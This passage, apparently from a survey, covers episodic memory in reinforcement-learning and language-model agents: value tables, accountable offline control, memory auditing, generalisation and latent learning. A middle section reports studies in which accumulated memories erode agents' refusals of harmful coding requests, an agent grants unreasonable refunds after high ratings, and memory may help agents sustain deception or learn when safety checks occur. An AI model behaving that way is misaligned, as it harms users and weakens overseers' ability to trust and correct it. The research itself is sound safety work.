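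A summary can lose details that seemed unimportant when the model wrote it, and can also introduce errors. When asked for someone's favourite video game, REMem answered Catan, which was only one of the person's interests. In another case, REMem answered that two adoptions were one month apart, while an agent using the original messages correctly calculated three months. Such mistakes can arise when the model writes the summary or when it reads it later, and the original text is needed to tell which.

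A record written partly by a language model can itself be wrong, which limits its use as a check on a neural network. In MFEC, a poor embedding may retrieve the wrong entry, but the return in that entry is still one the agent received. MemRL stores an observed reward alongside a language model's account of the run. If the account credits the wrong step for a success, later rewards will raise or lower the utility of a false lesson. Memento and the agents of Ferraz and colleagues keep the original plans or recordings, which at least show what the agent did. Text takes little storage, so an agent could put the summary in its prompt and keep the full episode for comparison.

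## Whether memory makes an agent's decisions traceable and predictable

A stored episode lets a person check what an agent did. It may not let the person explain that behaviour or foresee what the agent will do next. Four tests separate these claims:

1. Can an auditor name the records that went into a decision?
2. Did those records cause the decision, so that the agent would have acted differently without them?
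3. Does editing the records change the agent's behaviour as the editor expects?
4. Can an observer who holds the memory foresee the next action?

The last test needs a restriction, because anyone with a complete copy of an agent can run it and see what it does, whether the agent is a plain DQN or has a memory. A memory makes an agent more predictable only if an observer can predict its decisions from the records and the lookup rule, without running the network.

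### A value table is easy to trace and hard to edit

Decisions made from a table like MFEC's are traceable, because a log can list the entries behind each one. The list can be long, because each decision also depends on the entries for the actions the agent didn't choose. NEC uses 50 entries per action, so in a game with six possible actions each decision depends on 300 entries, and the agent makes about 15 decisions a second.

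An auditor can also easily test whether a row caused a decision by deleting it and recomputing, since the decision is arithmetic on the rows. Deleting one row often makes no difference, because neighbouring rows lead to the same choice. In the corridor, after the walks through both doors, stepping right on square 3 has a stored value of 8.1 and stepping left has 6.56. If the auditor deletes the 8.1 and the agent instead averages the values for the two nearest squares, it gets $(7.29 + 9)/2$, which is also about 8.1, so it still goes right.

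An edit can also fail because it changes only one decision and leaves old returns in the other rows. Suppose the right-hand door becomes dangerous, and an operator sets the value of stepping right on square 3 to 0. The agent now steps left to square 2, as the operator wanted. But stepping right on square 2 still has a stored value of 7.29, a return the agent earned at the right-hand door, while stepping left there is worth 1.8. The agent therefore goes back and forth between the two squares until a random move on square 3 sends it towards the dangerous door. If it gets through, the maximum rule replaces the operator's 0 with 8.1. DeepAveragers avoids this problem by solving the whole decision problem again after each change.

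An observer can predict MFEC's action in a state that exactly matches stored rows. If the keys are random projections, the observer can also make a reasonable guess in other states, because similar screens have similar keys. If the keys come from a trained embedding, as in NEC, the observer would have to run the network to find out which rows the agent will retrieve.

### Decisions as mixtures of examples

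Sun, Hüyük and colleagues (2023), in *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, designed a controller whose decisions can be traced to past examples. They had hospitals in mind, where a doctor might want to know which earlier patients support a treatment. The Accountable Offline Controller (AOC) learns from a fixed set of recorded decisions and expresses each new decision as a weighted mix of old ones.

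The controller first trains a network to predict outcomes. The network turns an observation, a proposed action and the recent history into a vector $b$, and a final linear layer $l$ turns the vector into a value. To judge a proposed action, the controller looks for recorded examples whose vectors surround the new one, and finds weights such that

$$b_t \approx \sum_c w_c\, b_c, \qquad w_c \ge 0, \qquad \sum_c w_c = 1$$

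Because the last layer is linear, the same weights can be applied to the recorded outcomes $v_c$:

$$\hat{v}(a_t) = \sum_c w_c\, v_c$$

Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, and three examples at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) had returns of 4, 8 and 6. A proposed action at (0.5, 0.25) lies inside their triangle. It is a mix of 25%, 50% and 25% of the three examples, and mixing their returns in the same proportions gives an estimated value of 6.5. Another proposed action, at (1, 1), lies outside the triangle. The nearest point in the triangle is (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the second and third examples, so the estimate is 7. The distance from the action to that point is 0.71, which Sun and colleagues call the *corpus residual*.

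A nearest-neighbour average has no such measure of fit, and it averages its cases even when they all lie on one side of the new one. AOC looks for the smallest group of examples that encloses the new case, using at most one more example than the vector has dimensions. An exhaustive search would take too long, so AOC searches only among the nearest neighbours. At each step it samples 100 possible actions, rejects those with large residuals, and takes the remaining action with the highest estimated value.

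The residual limits how far the mixture's value can be from the network's own value for the proposed action:

$$|l(\hat{b}) - l(b_t)| \le \lVert l \rVert \cdot r(b_t)$$

Here $\hat{b}$ is the closest mixture, $r(b_t)$ is the residual, and $\lVert l \rVert$ is the most the value can change per unit of distance. If the network fits the three examples exactly, its value at $(x, y)$ is $4 + 4x + 2y$, so $\lVert l \rVert$ is about 4.5 and the bound at (1, 1) is about 3.2. The network's value there is 10, 3 above the mixture's 7.

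Both values in this bound come from the network, so the bound measures how closely the examples reproduce the network's estimate, not how close that estimate is to the true return. If the network gives a wet aisle the same vector as a dry one, the residual can be zero while the estimate is badly wrong. Replacing the network's values for the examples with their recorded outcomes adds another discrepancy, unless the network fits those outcomes perfectly.

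### What happens when the controller stops rejecting actions

Sun and colleagues tested AOC on a pendulum that the agent must swing up and balance. In half of the recordings, the motor pushes the opposite way, so the agent must infer from recent history which system it is controlling. With 100,000 recorded steps, the smallest dataset they used, AOC scored −1.39, where higher is better. Model-predictive control, which plans with a learned neural model, scored −1.5, while averaging over $k$ nearest neighbours scored −849. In this task, the controller could provide examples for its decisions without performing worse.

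Most of that performance depends on rejecting unfamiliar actions. With 300,000 recorded steps, the controller scored −1.25 when it kept the 50% of candidates with the smallest residuals, −503 when it kept 90%, and −853 when it rejected none. DeepAveragers failed in the same way without its distance penalty.

The cutoff in these experiments is relative, so the controller always has candidates left, even if all 100 are far from anything in the record. To make the agent stop in an unfamiliar situation, an operator would need an absolute limit. A test with a simulated two-legged walker suggests that such a limit could work, because the residual stayed close to zero during steady walking and rose sharply after the researchers added random noise to the walker's actions.

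The explanations are also fairly long. When Sun and colleagues limited the number of examples the pendulum controller could use, it scored −671 with a limit of one, −510 with ten, −1.25 with 20 and −2.06 with 100. An auditor may therefore have to read about 20 weighted examples, each with its own history, to follow a single push on the pendulum.

The walker has four motor settings to choose at every step. Sampling actions at random failed, with a score of −90, while a neural network trained to imitate the data scored 209. When that network proposed the actions and AOC chose among them, the score rose to 277. However, the examples explain only why AOC chose one proposal over another, not why the network never proposed something else.

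### Changing a route by changing the data

Sun and colleagues used a maze to test whether people can steer AOC by editing its record. They collected 250 trips from each of four experts, none of whom had travelled all the way from start to goal. The agent could follow the first expert through an upper gate and then the third to the goal, or the second expert through a lower gate and then the fourth. At each step, the researchers could see which experts' trips supported the decision. Early on, these trips came from both the first and second experts, and after the gate they came from the expert whose route the agent had joined.

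The researchers then changed how often the first expert's trips appeared in the data. With the original data, 42 of 100 test trips used the upper gate. That number rose to 76 when the data included four copies of the first expert's trips, and fell to 17 when it included only a quarter of those trips. The agent still reached the goal in more than 90% of trips in the reported settings.

So AOC passes the third test on average. The edit shifted the odds in the expected direction but didn't determine which gate the agent would use on a particular trip. An editor who knew only the formula for the mixture would not have predicted that copying examples has any effect, because copying an example doesn't change which points a group of examples encloses. The copies probably matter because they crowd out other trips in the preliminary search for neighbours.

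### Hospital records and the missing reader

Sun and colleagues tested a variant of AOC on the records of more than 6,000 patients on a general medicine ward in California. The task was to decide whether to use an oxygen therapy device. The records contained no rewards, so the variant imitated the clinicians by mixing their recorded decisions instead of returns. It matched the clinicians' decisions on held-out cases about as often as an ordinary neural network did.

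This accuracy measures agreement with the clinicians, not whether oxygen helped the patients. The results for borderline cases may be more useful. For some patients, all the nearest neighbours had received the same treatment, while the examples that enclosed the patient included both treatments. This mixture could prompt a doctor to look more closely.

The experiments tested the controller but not how people would use its examples. A doctor might use the examples to catch a mistake, or might trust a bad recommendation more because it comes with examples from 20 real patients. Finding out which happens would require a study in which doctors review correct and incorrect decisions with and without the examples.

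### Is episodic control accountable?

Sun and colleagues class nearest-neighbour control as accountable. They say episodic control, with MFEC, NEC and EMDQN as examples, is not accountable because it learns values in a black box and needs an additional policy network to choose continuous actions.

The judgement is right for EMDQN, which uses its table only in training, but wrong for MFEC. With random projections, MFEC is a nearest-neighbour method that averages returns the agent received, under keys that never change, and it has no policy network. Continuous Episodic Control also has no policy network and copies stored actions, so the claim about continuous actions doesn't hold for it either. NEC falls between these cases because an auditor can list its entries, but part of each stored value may be an estimate, and a trained network computes the keys.

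AOC's vectors come from a trained network too. For complex tasks, Sun and colleagues suggest replacing recorded returns with learned action values. The examples cited for a decision would then support it with another network's estimates. It would be better to classify methods by what each row contains, how the agent finds it, and whether a network can override it than by their names.

### A route that people can read in advance

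Emmons and colleagues argue that users should be able to find out what an agent is going to do and why, which an ordinary policy network doesn't allow. A graph planner's plan lists the places the agent will head for next, and a developer can trace a failed plan to a faulty edge in the graph. Emmons and colleagues call this only a partial answer.

The list of waypoints shows more of the agent's plan than a value table, which shows only one choice at a time. For example, an observer can see that a route crosses a stairwell before the agent sets off. But the observer can't predict the individual movements, because a separate network controls them, and the route may change whenever the agent replans.

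A failure traced to an edge may not be caused by that edge. Suppose an agent fails to get from its third waypoint to its fourth. The edge may run through a wall, the agent may have mistaken its position because two corridors have similar embeddings, or the local policy may have steered it into a door frame. The log records all three as a failure on the same edge, and the cleanup procedure deletes that edge in every case. To find the cause, someone would have to check the agent's true position and let the local policy try again.

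Denser graphs are harder to edit. Suppose an operator wants to close a doorway, and the graph has 20 nodes near it on each side. If every node has an edge to every node on the other side, the operator must delete 400 edges in each direction, because any edge left in place keeps the route open. With two nodes on each side, there are only four edges to delete in each direction. Merging nodes therefore makes a plan easier to control as well as faster to compute.

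### Did the retrieved case make any difference?

An auditor can use a log to see which cases entered a language-model agent's prompt and sometimes why. In MemRL, Zhang and colleagues store a utility score with each memory entry, so the auditor can see that an entry was retrieved because of its past success despite only moderate similarity. But the language model then chooses the action, and the auditor can't explain that choice from the stored scores.

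In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether retrieved material affects what agents do by blanking it, scrambling it or replacing it with material from unrelated tasks. They used four agent designs, 13 language models and nine environments. Damaging full recordings of earlier attempts substantially lowered success on most tasks, but damaging summaries and lessons usually had little effect.

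ReasoningBank is an agent that stores only distilled lessons. Removing the lessons lowered its success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with meaningless characters barely lowered it. The agent therefore benefited mostly from having some text in that place, not from its content. An auditor who read the log would see a sensible lesson followed by a sensible action, and would probably conclude, wrongly, that the lesson's content led to the action.

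The difference between recordings and lessons persisted across six models ranging from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. On some tasks, even recordings had little effect. On two sets of 100 questions that required combining several facts, an agent with its memory intact scored 62 on one and 48 on the other. With its memory damaged in various ways, it scored 63 to 65 and 43 to 47. The model could apparently answer about as well from its own knowledge.

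Zhao and colleagues measured influence mainly through task success, which can miss the effect of a lesson that changes an agent's route when the agent still finishes the task. Their averages also can't show whether a particular record caused a particular action.

### Why one rerun is not enough

Removing a record from memory and rerunning the agent may not show whether the record affected a decision, because language-model agents vary from run to run. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) reran an agent without memory on tasks it had usually solved without memory, and it failed 9.7% of the time.

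Testing one record therefore takes many runs. Suppose an agent fails in 6 of 20 runs with a record and in 2 of 20 without it. If the record had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear by chance almost a quarter of the time.

Lee and colleagues also examined 355 failures by agents with memory on tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without it. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one, found where they diverged, and looked for a cause. It traced 184 failures, or 52%, to a stored item that the agent had followed. In 70 of these, the item was wrong. In the others, the agent applied a valid item where it didn't belong, misused it, or overlooked a better one. The model found no link to memory in the remaining 171 failures. These are one model's judgements, but they suggest that memory did not cause about half of the new failures.

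Some of the wrong lessons would have been easy to catch. One lesson for a household task was that the job was done once an object stood beside a lit lamp, but the recording the lesson was drawn from contradicted this. Lee and colleagues therefore built WikiTrace, which links each lesson to the full recording of the original run and to an account of why that run succeeded or failed. The agent can open these when a lesson is vague, conflicts with another or comes from a failed task.

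Across eight sets of tasks, WikiTrace averaged 90.2, compared with 87.0 for an agent with the same lessons but no links and 79.5 for one with no memory. It failed 4.5% of the tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, while the agent with unlinked lessons failed 6.5%. In the text-based environments, it opened a source in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. It also did better than the agent with unlinked lessons in runs where it opened no sources, so checking sources can't explain the whole improvement. The different prompt may also have helped.

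Another approach tests a memory before the agent relies on it. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method for answering questions about long conversations. The method checks whether each candidate memory improves the answer, and rejects memories with harmful or unstable effects.

### Editing a case memory

What an agent stores can greatly affect its performance. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* compared four policies for adding records. One kept a small, fixed set of correct examples, and another stored everything. A third used a language model to choose what to store, and the strictest kept only runs that matched the known correct answer. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly.

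| Policy | Questions about health records | Predicting a car's path | Detecting network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Store everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Language model decides | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Store only correct runs | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The language model's weights stayed the same throughout. For health records, the strict storage policy was three times as accurate as storing everything, but for network attacks the choice of policy made little difference. Someone editing the agent's memory can therefore expect better records to help overall, but can't tell from the records alone how much.

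The agents' tendency to copy retrieved cases was stronger when the stored task was more similar to the new one, which may also help an observer predict what they will do. If an agent has booked the same trip three times, an observer can reasonably guess that it will do much the same the fourth time. But the researchers compared running averages over the whole sequence of tasks, which don't show how often a guess about one action would be right. The guess is also least useful for unfamiliar tasks, where a warning would matter most.

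### Behaviour that changes while the weights stay fixed

An agent's behaviour can change while its model's weights stay fixed if its memory keeps growing. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through a set of ordinary software problems three times and store the strategies it learned. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% and produced harmful code for 20.6%, up from 0.6%. The result doesn't show whether particular strategies caused the change or whether a long prompt about solving problems was enough.

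In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memory of past successes favored a bad action. In one case, a medical assistant that had earned good ratings for reassuring people had to respond to a new user who had been shot, and one model suggested deep breathing. Several leading models followed the misleading memory in more than 60% of cases, but none behaved unsafely in these cases without it.

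An agent's behaviour can change suddenly. In one simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, researchers gave the agent ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. The logs showed that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. This is a good example of tracing a change after the fact, although the researchers inferred the cause from the logs, and ten questions are a small test. An observer reading the same logs before the change would have seen only another satisfied customer and had little reason to expect it.

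Telling agents to treat memories as references rather than rules helped only partly. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. In cases with misleading histories, the average rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

Agents don't always become steadily less safe as they accumulate memories. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), agents with misleading memories behaved unsafely in 75.9%, 75.2% and 80.1% of cases over three rounds, with no clear trend. When biased user feedback rewarded the wrong behaviour, the rate rose from 71.6% to 84.9% and then 87.8%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that GPT-4o agents became steadily less safe as they stored successful attempts at harmful tasks. Storing refusals as well made the agents safer but less useful.

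An auditor could approve every entry in an agent's memory and still miss their combined effect on its behavior. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) gave agents procedures drawn from harmless tasks. The agents became better at harmless tasks but also more likely to take unsafe actions when they received harmful requests. Harmless procedures written by experts had a similar effect. An agent therefore needs new safety tests as its memory changes.

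### DeChant's case for controlling agent memory

DeChant (2025) anticipated some of these results in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, suggesting that recalled episodes could act like examples in a prompt and override a model's safety training, even if nobody had chosen them for that purpose. DeChant also describes a household robot that sees its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour. When asked to bake cookies, the robot enters the neighbour's flat, because it remembers the event accurately but never understood that the owner had permission.

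DeChant warns that memory could make an agent unpredictable and could also help it keep a deception consistent, retain private information, and learn when safety checks usually happen. The evidence on deception is indirect. In one experiment, GPT-4 deceived strategically about three times as often with a scratchpad for its reasoning as without one. A scratchpad is working memory, not a store of past episodes, so the experiment doesn't show that episodic memory has the same effect.

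Memory also has safety benefits in this account. A person can't watch everything an agent does, but can examine its record later. An agent's own history may also be easier to withhold from it than public facts, which it could find again online. To secure these benefits, DeChant proposes that people be able to interpret memories, add or delete them, and detach them from the rest of the system, and that agents not be able to edit them.

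Each proposal helps with some of the four tests, but none guarantees a pass. Detachable memories let an auditor rerun a decision with a record removed. Readable memories help an auditor identify the records behind a decision, but a readable lesson may have no influence, and lessons that are harmless individually may have a bad influence when combined. Deleting an episode may change nothing if similar episodes remain. Anyone who can write to a memory can tamper with it, so an audit also depends on who has write access.

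The ban on editing by agents conflicts with most of the systems described so far. MFEC overwrites lower returns, MemRL revises its utilities, and many language-model agents write summaries and discard old runs. WikiTrace comes closer to complying because it keeps the original recordings unchanged and gives the agent read-only access during new tasks. A designer could let the agent revise a working memory while a separate log keeps every original episode and every change. The log would preserve the evidence for an audit, but also any private information that a user had asked the agent to forget.

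## Tasks that differ from anything stored

A memory holds only what the agent has experienced, and a new task can differ from that experience in several ways. The table shows each kind of change for an agent that has stored its returns from the corridor.

| What changes | Example | What a lookup of stored returns gives |
|---|---|---|
| The state | The agent starts between two familiar squares, or far beyond them | A good estimate between the squares, a poor one beyond them |
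| The reward | The two doors swap rewards | The old values, which now favour the wrong door |
| The goal | The agent must fetch a key it once walked past | Nothing useful, because no stored return concerns the key |
| The combination | The answer follows only from two experiences taken together | The outcome of one experience, or an average |

### New states, between and beyond the old ones

Stepping right has a value of 8.1 on square 3 and 9 on square 4. If value changes smoothly with distance, the true value halfway between the squares is about 8.54, and the average of the two stored values is 8.55. Estimating between known cases like this is *interpolation*, and nearest-neighbour averages do it well when the cases are close together.

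If the corridor had ten more squares on the left, its far end would be 15 steps from the right-hand door, and stepping right from there would be worth 2.29. The nearest stored square is square 1, so the lookup returns that square's value of 6.56, almost three times the correct value. The stored values fall steadily from right to left, but an average can't continue that trend past the last stored case, which would require *extrapolation* (estimating beyond the known cases).

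MFEC did well in the Labyrinth mazes with hardly any exact matches, so lookup with random projections has some ability to interpolate. Hu and colleagues write that such lookup has little ability to generalise, which is about right only for extrapolation.

A robot that copies recorded movements has trouble even with situations that fall between the recorded ones. If the cup is two centimetres to the right of where it was in the nearest demonstration, the copied movement misses by two centimetres. In *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning*, Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues (2026) therefore give a network the nearest demonstrations, their actions, and the difference between each demonstrated state and the current one, so that it can learn how an action should change when the state does. Across simulated control and robot manipulation, this improved performance by 15 to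 46% over standard behaviour cloning, which trains a network to map states directly to an expert's actions.

### Which kinds of memory help on held-out tasks

In *Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory*, Faulkner, Hansen and colleagues (2019) built 13 tasks to separate interpolation from extrapolation. Each task has a scale, such as the size of an arena or the length of a delay. The agents trained at a small and a large scale, then faced one test at a scale between the two and another at a scale beyond the larger one. Both tests also used new colours, images, movements or goal positions.

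The researchers combined an LSTM, a recurrent network that served as working memory, with an episodic memory. The episodic memory saved the activations of the agent's networks at every step, found the ten saved keys nearest to the current query, and passed a weighted average of their contents to the LSTM as extra input. Some agents also had the auxiliary training task of predicting their own future observations. The table shows average scores, where 0 is random play and 100 is human performance.

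| Agent | Training | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 73.0 | 40.2 | 35.6 |
| LSTM and prediction task | 77.6 | 42.7 | 37.7 |
| LSTM and episodic memory | 78.7 | 50.0 | 45.8 |
| All three | 92.9 | 56.2 | 52.6 |

Adding episodic memory to the LSTM raised the score by about 6 points in training and 10 points on each held-out test. The averages are uncertain by several points, but memory seems to help more when conditions change.

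Episodic memory helped most when the agent had to recognise something it had already seen. In one task, the agent sees a series of images, each with a direction in which to look, and earns a reward for looking the right way when an image returns. On the longest version, with images it had never seen in training, the LSTM scored 32 out of 75 without episodic memory and 72 with it. In another task, the agent sees a digit, later sees it again among three others, and must then recall where it was. On this task, the plain LSTM did better than every agent with episodic memory.

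All the agents did worse outside training on the harder tasks. In an empty arena with an invisible goal, the full agent earned 13.0 in training, compared with 4.9 for a person. In an arena of intermediate size, it earned 0.23, barely above the 0.15 from random movement, while a person earned 1.70. That size was between those used in training, but the goal was also in a part of the arena where none had appeared in training. Because every held-out test changed two things at once, the results don't show how much of the loss came from scale. The full agent's score fell by only 3.6 points on average from the intermediate size to the largest.

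The researchers wiped the memory after every episode, so it held no training experience during a test. The experiment therefore measures whether skill at using a memory carries over to new conditions. An agent that keeps its past cases also needs this skill, but it must find the right case among thousands of old ones too.

### When the rewards change

If the corridor's doors swap rewards, the table still gives 8.1 for stepping right on square 3, though that move is now worth 1.62. MFEC would keep 8.1 forever because of its maximum rule, and NEC would revise it only after more visits. The record of where each walk led is still correct, but the stored returns are outdated because they also depend on the old rewards.

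*Successor features* keep the two apart. They assume that each reward is a weighted sum of features of what happened:

$$r_t = \phi_t \cdot w, \qquad \psi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{j} \phi_{t+j}\right], \qquad Q(s,a) = \psi(s,a)\cdot w$$

The vector $\phi_t$ lists the features of a step, $w$ gives the reward for each feature, and $\psi$ is the discounted future total of each feature. In the corridor, the features could be "left by the left door" and "left by the right door". Under "always go right", stepping right on square 3 has $\psi = (0, 0.81)$. Under "always go left", stepping left there has $\psi = (0.81, 0)$. With rewards of 2 for the left door and 10 for the right, stepping right is worth 8.1 and stepping left 1.62. When the rewards are swapped, $\psi$ stays the same but the two values switch, so the agent turns left before taking any new steps.

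This works only because the agent kept a record of going left. Under "always go right", stepping left on square 3 means turning round again, so its vector is $(0, 0.656)$ and the move is worth 1.31 after the swap. An agent with only that record would still choose the poor door. *Generalised policy improvement* therefore keeps the features for each policy $i$ learned on an earlier task, and takes the action that looks best under any of them:

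$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \max_i \psi_i(s,a)\cdot w$$

*Successor Feature Neural Episodic Control* (Emukpere, Alameda-Pineda and Reinke, 2021) stores these vectors in NEC's memory instead of action values. The agent finds its nearest neighbours as NEC does, averages their vectors, and multiplies the average by the current reward weights.

The new agent was tested in a simulated building with four rooms and 12 objects of three kinds. It had to reach a goal, for a reward of 1, and collect or avoid objects on the way. Every 20,000 steps, each kind of object got a new random reward between −1 and 1, for a total of 50 tasks. The new agent had the highest average return over ten runs. It learned faster than SFQL, which learns successor features by gradient descent, and transferred better than NEC, which had to learn each task from scratch. Without the step that reuses old policies, it performed about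 the same as NEC. The transfer therefore came from re-evaluating behaviour learned for earlier tasks, and storing features alone was not enough.

Emukpere and colleagues gave the agent the features and exact reward weights for every task. When it had to learn the weights from experience, its performance dropped and plain NEC did best. The agent used raw state vectors as keys, and early attempts to learn an embedding gave poor results. SFQL was catching up by the end, and the researchers expect that it would overtake their agent, much as networks overtook NEC in Atari.

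Still, separating outcomes from rewards would help the operator in the earlier example, who wanted the agent to avoid a dangerous door. With successor features, the operator changes the weight for that door and every row gives a new value. This covers only outcomes that somebody chose to count, so if no feature records wet floors, the operator has no weight to change. It also doesn't help if the corridor changes, because bricking up a door makes the stored vectors as out of date as the returns.

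### When the answer needs several experiences

A memory graph can join the start of one episode to the end of another when the two episodes share a place. Many problems require combining experiences in ways that a shared place does not make possible. The clearest tests of this kind of combination come from language models, where the experiences are sentences.

A *nearest-neighbour language model* stores every position in a large body of text. The key is the network's internal representation of the text up to that point, and the value is the word that came next. To predict a word, the system finds similar positions and mixes their next words with the network's own prediction:

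$$p(\text{word}) = \lambda\, p_{\text{neighbours}}(\text{word}) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{network}}(\text{word})$$

*Generalization through Memorization* (2019) introduced the nearest neighbor language model and reported much better word prediction. It suggested that judging which contexts are similar may be easier than predicting the next word.

*Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024) tested whether better prediction also means better answers. Stores of up to 610 million tokens were added to three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A store of encyclopedia articles, news and reviews improved all three models' prediction on similar text. It also helped somewhat on tasks that mainly require recognising a pattern, such as judging whether a customer review is positive. On that task, Llama 2's score rose from 74.6% to 77.0%.

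The stores lowered scores on most reasoning tasks. Llama 2 solved 14.8% of a set of school mathematics problems without a store, 12.1% with the general store and 13.5% with a store of mathematics textbooks. Most of the other losses were small, and a few scores rose. Some of the gains on simple tasks are doubtful. The mathematics store raised Llama 2's accuracy in judging film reviews from 79.7% to 82.6%, but Geng and colleagues attribute one such success to coincidence, since the retrieved passages were unrelated to the review.

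In one example of the lookup failing, a question asked for an actor who had starred in one television series and made a guest appearance in another. The network alone named the right actor. The neighbours were passages about the first series, which matched only half of the question, and the combined system named another of that series' stars. Suppose the network gives the right name a probability of 0.45 and the wrong one 0.35, and all the neighbours favour the wrong one. If the lookup has a weight of $\lambda = 0.2$, the right name gets 0.36 and the wrong one 0.48. The lookup adds up the votes from similar positions in the text, but it has no step that combines information from two passages.

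Better retrieval solves only part of this problem. Using models that are small by current standards, Geng and colleagues rebuilt the store so that the correct answer was always among the neighbours. Accuracy on a set of science questions rose from 55.8% to 95.6%, but on questions that required combining facts from different articles it rose only from 25.1% to 49.9%. A far larger store might improve accuracy, but it would not be enough, because the system failed on about half of the multi-article questions even with the correct answer among the neighbours.

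Memory can support composition if a network processes what it retrieves. In one of Faulkner and colleagues' tasks, coloured objects have a hidden ranking by value. The agent learns which object is worth more in several pairs of neighbours in the ranking, then must choose between two objects it has never seen together. When tested with new colours and a longer ranking than in training, the LSTM scored 7.3, the LSTM with episodic memory 8.8, and people 7.2. The memory returned stored activations, and the LSTM had learned to work out the ranking from them.

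### Latent learning and new goals

In experiments that Edward Tolman described in 1948, rats explored mazes when they were neither hungry nor thirsty and ignored the food and water they passed. When they were hungry later, they went straight to the food. This is *latent learning*, in which an animal learns something that is irrelevant to what it is doing at the time but useful later. Damage to the hippocampus impairs latent learning in some experiments but not others.

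In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that neural networks mostly lack this ability and that episodic memory can supply it. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on tasks where they controlled exactly which information was explicit in the training data.

One task used made-up facts about 1,000 entities, such as "dax are fiercer than fep". Each fact implies its reverse, in this case that fep are meeker than dax. The training data contained 20,000 facts and the reverses of all but 200. The network could repeat those 200 facts in their original direction, and it could reverse a fact that was in its prompt. It got almost none of the missing reverses right when the facts were not in its prompt.

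Another task used 4,096 codebooks, each of which translates 40 symbols into others. For some codebooks, the training data included the full list of translations but never used certain symbols in a coded message. The network could recite the list, and it could encode those symbols when the list was in its prompt, but without the list in its prompt it again scored close to zero. It had stored the translations in its weights, but only in a form it could use to recite them.

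For navigation, the researchers put 20 objects in each grid maze and trained the agent to reach 15 of them. They then tested it on the other five, which it had often passed but never had as goals. One version used reinforcement learning with images in 3,072 mazes, and another imitated optimal routes in 100 mazes drawn with text characters. In both, the network did much worse on the five new goals than on the old ones, though above zero, since wandering sometimes finds an object.

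The researchers then added retrieval during both training and testing. Before each task, the system placed relevant past episodes in the network's input, usually mixed with irrelevant ones. The network now did very well on the fact and codebook tests it had failed before. In the mazes, it improved significantly but remained far below its performance on trained goals.

On the reversal task, retrieving irrelevant episodes gave no benefit, so the gain from retrieval didn't come from more varied input. The amount of text doesn't explain the gain either. Larger training batches didn't help the ordinary network on that task or on the codebooks, even though they gave it more text to learn from than the network with retrieval had.

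### Why a whole episode can do more than a value

Suppose the corridor agent passes a key on square 2 on its way out of the left door. The table stores a return of 1.8 for that step but doesn't record the key, because the key had no effect on the reward. If someone later asks for the key, the agent has nothing to look up. A record of the full episode includes the key's position, and a network that reads that record can work out where to go.

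The methods above fail when a new task needs information they didn't store. A stored return records only how much reward followed under the old rewards, and a nearest-neighbour language model stores only the next word for each context. Successor features can be used for more tasks, but only if the rewards depend on features chosen in advance. A stored episode can be searched after the agent knows its task, but the agent must rely on a network to find the relevant information.

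Lampinen and colleagues used an *oracle*, a procedure that already knew which episodes were relevant. An ordinary retriever would look for similar tasks and could miss the episode with the key, because its recorded task was leaving by the left door. In the text mazes, the oracle supplied only routes that started at or near the agent's position and included the target object. The agent could therefore reach a new goal by following a recorded route until the object came into view, which is useful but far short of planning a route from any starting point.

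The network also has to learn how to use what it retrieves. When the researchers removed the training examples in which a fact and its reverse appeared together, success on the missing reverses fell to about 12%, even when the right facts were retrieved. A similar change lowered success on the codebooks to about 6%. The reinforcement-learning agent needed practice with several goals in the same maze during each episode, and it did not generalise well with only 100 training mazes. Some of Ferraz and colleagues' language models needed similar practice before retrieved cases helped them.

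Retrieval helped less on a larger set of facts in more natural sentences, including two-step inferences, probably because the training data had few examples of reasoning within one document. The ordinary network did fairly well on this set when related facts hinted at the answer. For example, if most birds in the data have wings, the network can guess that an eagle does. So networks sometimes generalise to facts that their training data only implies. Developers can also add the missing reversed statements to the training data, but they then have to guess which questions will matter later.

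Another risk is that the network copies the episode instead of adapting it. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) examines this in a language model that writes short programs. The prompt contains ten earlier attempts at the same problem with their rewards, and the researchers measure how much more likely the model is to reproduce the best or worst attempt when the prompt includes it. The paper concludes that learning from rewarded attempts in a prompt is closer to imitation than to reinforcement learning. An agent that learns this way gains little from an episode recorded for a different goal.

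### When neural policies behave like lookup tables

Two lines of work in robotics and games suggest that many networks copy, as memories do, although the discussion so far has assumed that networks generalise.

*REGENT* (Sridhar, Dutta et al., 2024) compared generalist agents, each a single network trained on many games and robot tasks, with an almost trivial rule called Retrieve and Play. The rule has no trained policy. It searches a few expert demonstrations for the state most similar to the current one and repeats the action taken there. In new Atari games and new tasks for a simulated robot arm, it beat JAT, an open-source version of DeepMind's generalist agent Gato, even after JAT had trained further on the same demonstrations. In another set of games, it beat MTT, a generalist agent that can use demonstrations in its input. The environments randomly repeated some of the agent's actions,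 so replaying a fixed sequence would not have been enough.

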